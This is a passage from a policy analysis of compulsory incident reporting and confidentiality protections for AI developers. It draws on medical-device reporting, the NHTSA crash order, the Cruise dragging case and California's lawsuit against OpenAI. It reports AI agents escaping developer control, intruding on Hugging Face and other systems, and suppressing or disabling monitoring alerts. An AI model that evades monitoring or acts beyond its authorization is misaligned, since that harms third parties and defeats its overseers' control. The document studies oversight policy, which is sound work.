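The review doesn't show that legal duties fail. Most of the reporters were health professionals, who report voluntarily in many countries. Doctors in some countries, including France and Sweden, have a legal duty to report, but authorities have rarely punished them for not reporting. The review was not designed to isolate the effect of such duties, so it doesn't show what a well-enforced one would achieve.

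Medical device reporting gives better evidence of how companies act under a firm deadline. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days of learning of them. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them on time. They sent about 9% over six months after learning of the event, and three companies accounted for more than half of these. Many of the rest lacked a usable date.

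The duty evidently works fairly well for most device companies, at least for the reports they send, but the study couldn't count the reports that never arrived. Its finding about the three companies is still useful to an enforcer, because outsiders can discover which companies are persistently late if a regulator publishes dates.

### The crash order for automated vehicles

The closest American precedent for compulsory reporting by AI companies is a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued to more than 100 companies in June 2021. It covered automated driving systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

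Companies had to report a crash within one day of learning that someone had died or gone to hospital, an airbag had gone off, a vehicle had needed towing, or a pedestrian or cyclist had been hit. They had to send an update ten days later. They reported minor crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. A crash counted if the system had been on during the 30 seconds before it, so a company could not avoid reporting by claiming that the driver had taken over at the last moment or that its software was not to blame. Companies that failed to report could be fined nearly $23,000 a day, up to about $115 million.

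The order soon gave NHTSA data it had not had before. The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and contained 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them reported by Tesla, and 130 involving automated vehicles. NHTSA warned against ranking the companies by these numbers, because Tesla had many more Level 2 cars on the road and they sent crash data back automatically. A carmaker without such a connection might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. As with ASRS, the number of reports depended partly on how easily the reporter could learn of incidents.

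NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and no longer have to file the ten-day update. They don't have to report a Level 2 crash if the only trigger was that a vehicle needed towing, and they have to report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. These changes reduce paperwork, but they also mean a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is not good evidence of safer cars.

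Two months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency could spot the delays because each report included both the crash date and the submission date.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, broke the order in a different way. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left the dragging out of its first two reports.

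A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff played a video for officials and expected it to show the dragging without their having to describe it. California's motor vehicle department said it saw only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

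Cruise later agreed to pay fines of $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024 and $500,000 to the Justice Department in November, the second for submitting a false report. It also paid California's utilities regulator $112,500. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's driverless service stopped, its chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

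Cruise's case suggests that it is easier to make companies file reports than to make them report honestly. It also suggests that the threat of losing permission to operate may deter companies better than a fine. American developers of frontier models don't need a permit, so an AI regulator couldn't make that threat unless a legislature gave it the power to.

### How anyone discovers a missing report

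Cruise's omission came out within weeks because the crash happened on a public street, there was a video, and several agencies were asking questions. DuPont's silence about PFOA lasted two decades, until a farmer's lawsuit exposed it. The chance of discovery can evidently vary widely, and research on corporate fraud gives a rough idea of how high it is in an industry with compulsory audits.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud is detected in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its clients had to find new auditors, who examined them unusually closely. The paper compares the fraud that came to light at these companies with what came to light elsewhere. Fraud and unreported safety findings differ in many ways, but a listed company's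 accounts get much more outside scrutiny than an AI developer's logs, so one in three may be an optimistic guess for AI.

The same three researchers had earlier studied who exposed fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators each uncovered a substantial share, often more than the auditors or the securities regulator did. Employees exposed about 41% of the cases in healthcare, compared with about 14% in other industries. In healthcare, a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards persuade some people to come forward when protection from dismissal does not.

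The AI incidents of 2026 reached the public by several routes.

| Case | Who noticed it first | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | The victim | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's |
| Three intrusions by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, in a review that began after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, about two months later | In September, the month OpenAI told the Australian government |
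| Visa applications and police tip | Anthropic, in a wider review | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Total of more than 80 losses of control in testing | OpenAI | California's lawsuit |

As far as the public record shows, no reporting law brought any of these cases to light. Only Hugging Face identified an intrusion before the developer did. The other cases might well have stayed secret if the two developers had not disclosed them.

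The list contains only incidents that somebody disclosed, so it probably overstates how often incidents are disclosed. It also shows that companies disclose embarrassing events without a legal duty, at least when a rival has just done the same and politicians are paying attention.

A random audit could raise the chance of discovery, especially for a company that hides incidents repeatedly. Suppose a developer conceals ten incidents in a year, each in the records of a different test, and an institute examines a fifth of all test records at random. The chance that it examines at least one of the ten is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If the developer hides only one incident, the chance is 20%. The audit would need the original logs and reviewers who could recognise an incident.

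No audit or whistleblower can reveal an incident that neither the staff nor the logs recorded. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 22 August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* adds that developers would look for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and expose confidential information. Such a rule would make it harder for developers to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, and inspectors could check whether the monitors were running without first finding an incident.

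### What a fine is worth

California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for the same company, close to the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion would still face a maximum of $1 million in California, but up to $1.5 billion in the EU.

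A company deciding whether to hide an incident will also consider how likely it is to be caught. If the chance is one in ten, the smaller company's expected penalty is $100,000 in California and $1.5 million in the EU. If the chance is one in three, as in the fraud research, the expected penalties rise to about $333,000 and $5 million. These figures assume the maximum penalty, which regulators seldom impose.

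Reporting costs money too. Suppose a report leads to $2 million in bad publicity, legal fees and delay. A company that stays silent and is found out loses the same $2 million and also pays the fine. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the total of the fine and the $2 million, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is less than $2 million.

Now suppose the law keeps a prompt report confidential and out of court, which cuts the cost of reporting to $200,000. A company that hides the incident doesn't get this protection, so being found out still costs it $2 million plus the fine.

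| Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper, without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 67% | 6.7% |
| $15 million | 12% | 1.2% |
| $1.5 billion | 0.13% | 0.013% |

Without protection, California's fine would deter this company from hiding an incident only if the company expected to be caught in at least two cases out of three. With protection, one case in 15 would be enough. The costs are invented, but whatever they are, cutting the cost of a report by nine-tenths also cuts the necessary chance of discovery by nine-tenths. A state that can't easily find hidden incidents and doesn't want to impose enormous fines therefore has a good reason to protect companies that report.

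The calculation also shows why protection alone is weak. If there is no fine and nobody is likely to find out, even a $200,000 report costs more than silence. Some companies would report anyway, out of conscience or because they expected the truth to come out, and a duty is meant to make the others report too.

Executives don't base every decision on averages. Losing a permit can destroy a company, as Cruise found, and a director may worry more about personal liability than about a fine that shareholders pay.

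### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group outside government. In February 2026 it claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was complying, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Outsiders could examine OpenAI's published safety report on the model, which was part of the dispute, but they could not have examined an incident report because the law keeps those confidential.

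The much larger case began on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had pointed out in September that SB 53 did not cover the breach. The state relied instead on two older laws, its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, broke its own policies, and misled the public about how carefully it ran such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told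 it. OpenAI's published timeline includes an internal alert on 19 July, so the court may have to decide which account of the discovery is right.

California's most important allegation about unreported incidents is that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but officials learned the number through an investigation, not because a law required OpenAI to report it.

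The state did not get everything it wanted from OpenAI, even with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. According to the passage quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company sent public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office has since asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch. In other words, the state is looking for whistleblowers because it doubts that it has the full record.

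OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address its models' misbehaviour and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

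The penalties are hard to predict. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Either could matter more than the fines.

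Other governments are using general powers too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that want answers about the breach. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

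Supporters of confidential reporting can cite the California case, in which the state has used OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. The complaint also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

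Advocates of a duty can answer that OpenAI had published a great deal without revealing the total of more than 80, and that the state needed legal power to obtain it. Both sides seem to be right, because the lawsuit makes voluntary disclosure riskier, and OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had left out a figure the public would want to know.

### Rivals or complements

Duties and protections are mostly complements. A duty makes silence risky and protection makes reporting safer, so when both are in place, neither has to be as strong to change a company's decision. Denmark used both and received far more reports. American drug safety rules place a duty on manufacturers but depend on volunteers to notice and report side effects, most of which go unreported. The order on automated vehicles shows that a duty with serious penalties can produce useful data quickly, but the Cruise case shows that a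 company that fears penalties may still leave out the worst part of an incident.

Duties and protections work against each other when the protection covers too much. If a report excused whatever conduct it described, a developer could skip an expensive safeguard, wait for an agent to escape, and then report the escape to avoid the penalty. A law can prevent this by protecting only the report, not the conduct it describes, and it could punish failure to report separately and more severely.

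The evidence for combining a duty to report with protection for people who report is weaker than its popularity suggests. None of the studies cited here varied the duty and the protection independently, and the most striking result comes from one Danish company. Air traffic controllers reporting their own mistakes also faced a different choice from an AI developer reporting a test result that could delay a product worth billions.

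In the United States, several governments could also punish a developer for the same event. If California promised not to use a prompt report in court, New York might still do so, and private plaintiffs could sue in either state. A developer's lawyers would judge the promise by the least protective place where the report could be used. Only Congress could make a promise covering the whole country, as Denmark's parliament could for Denmark.
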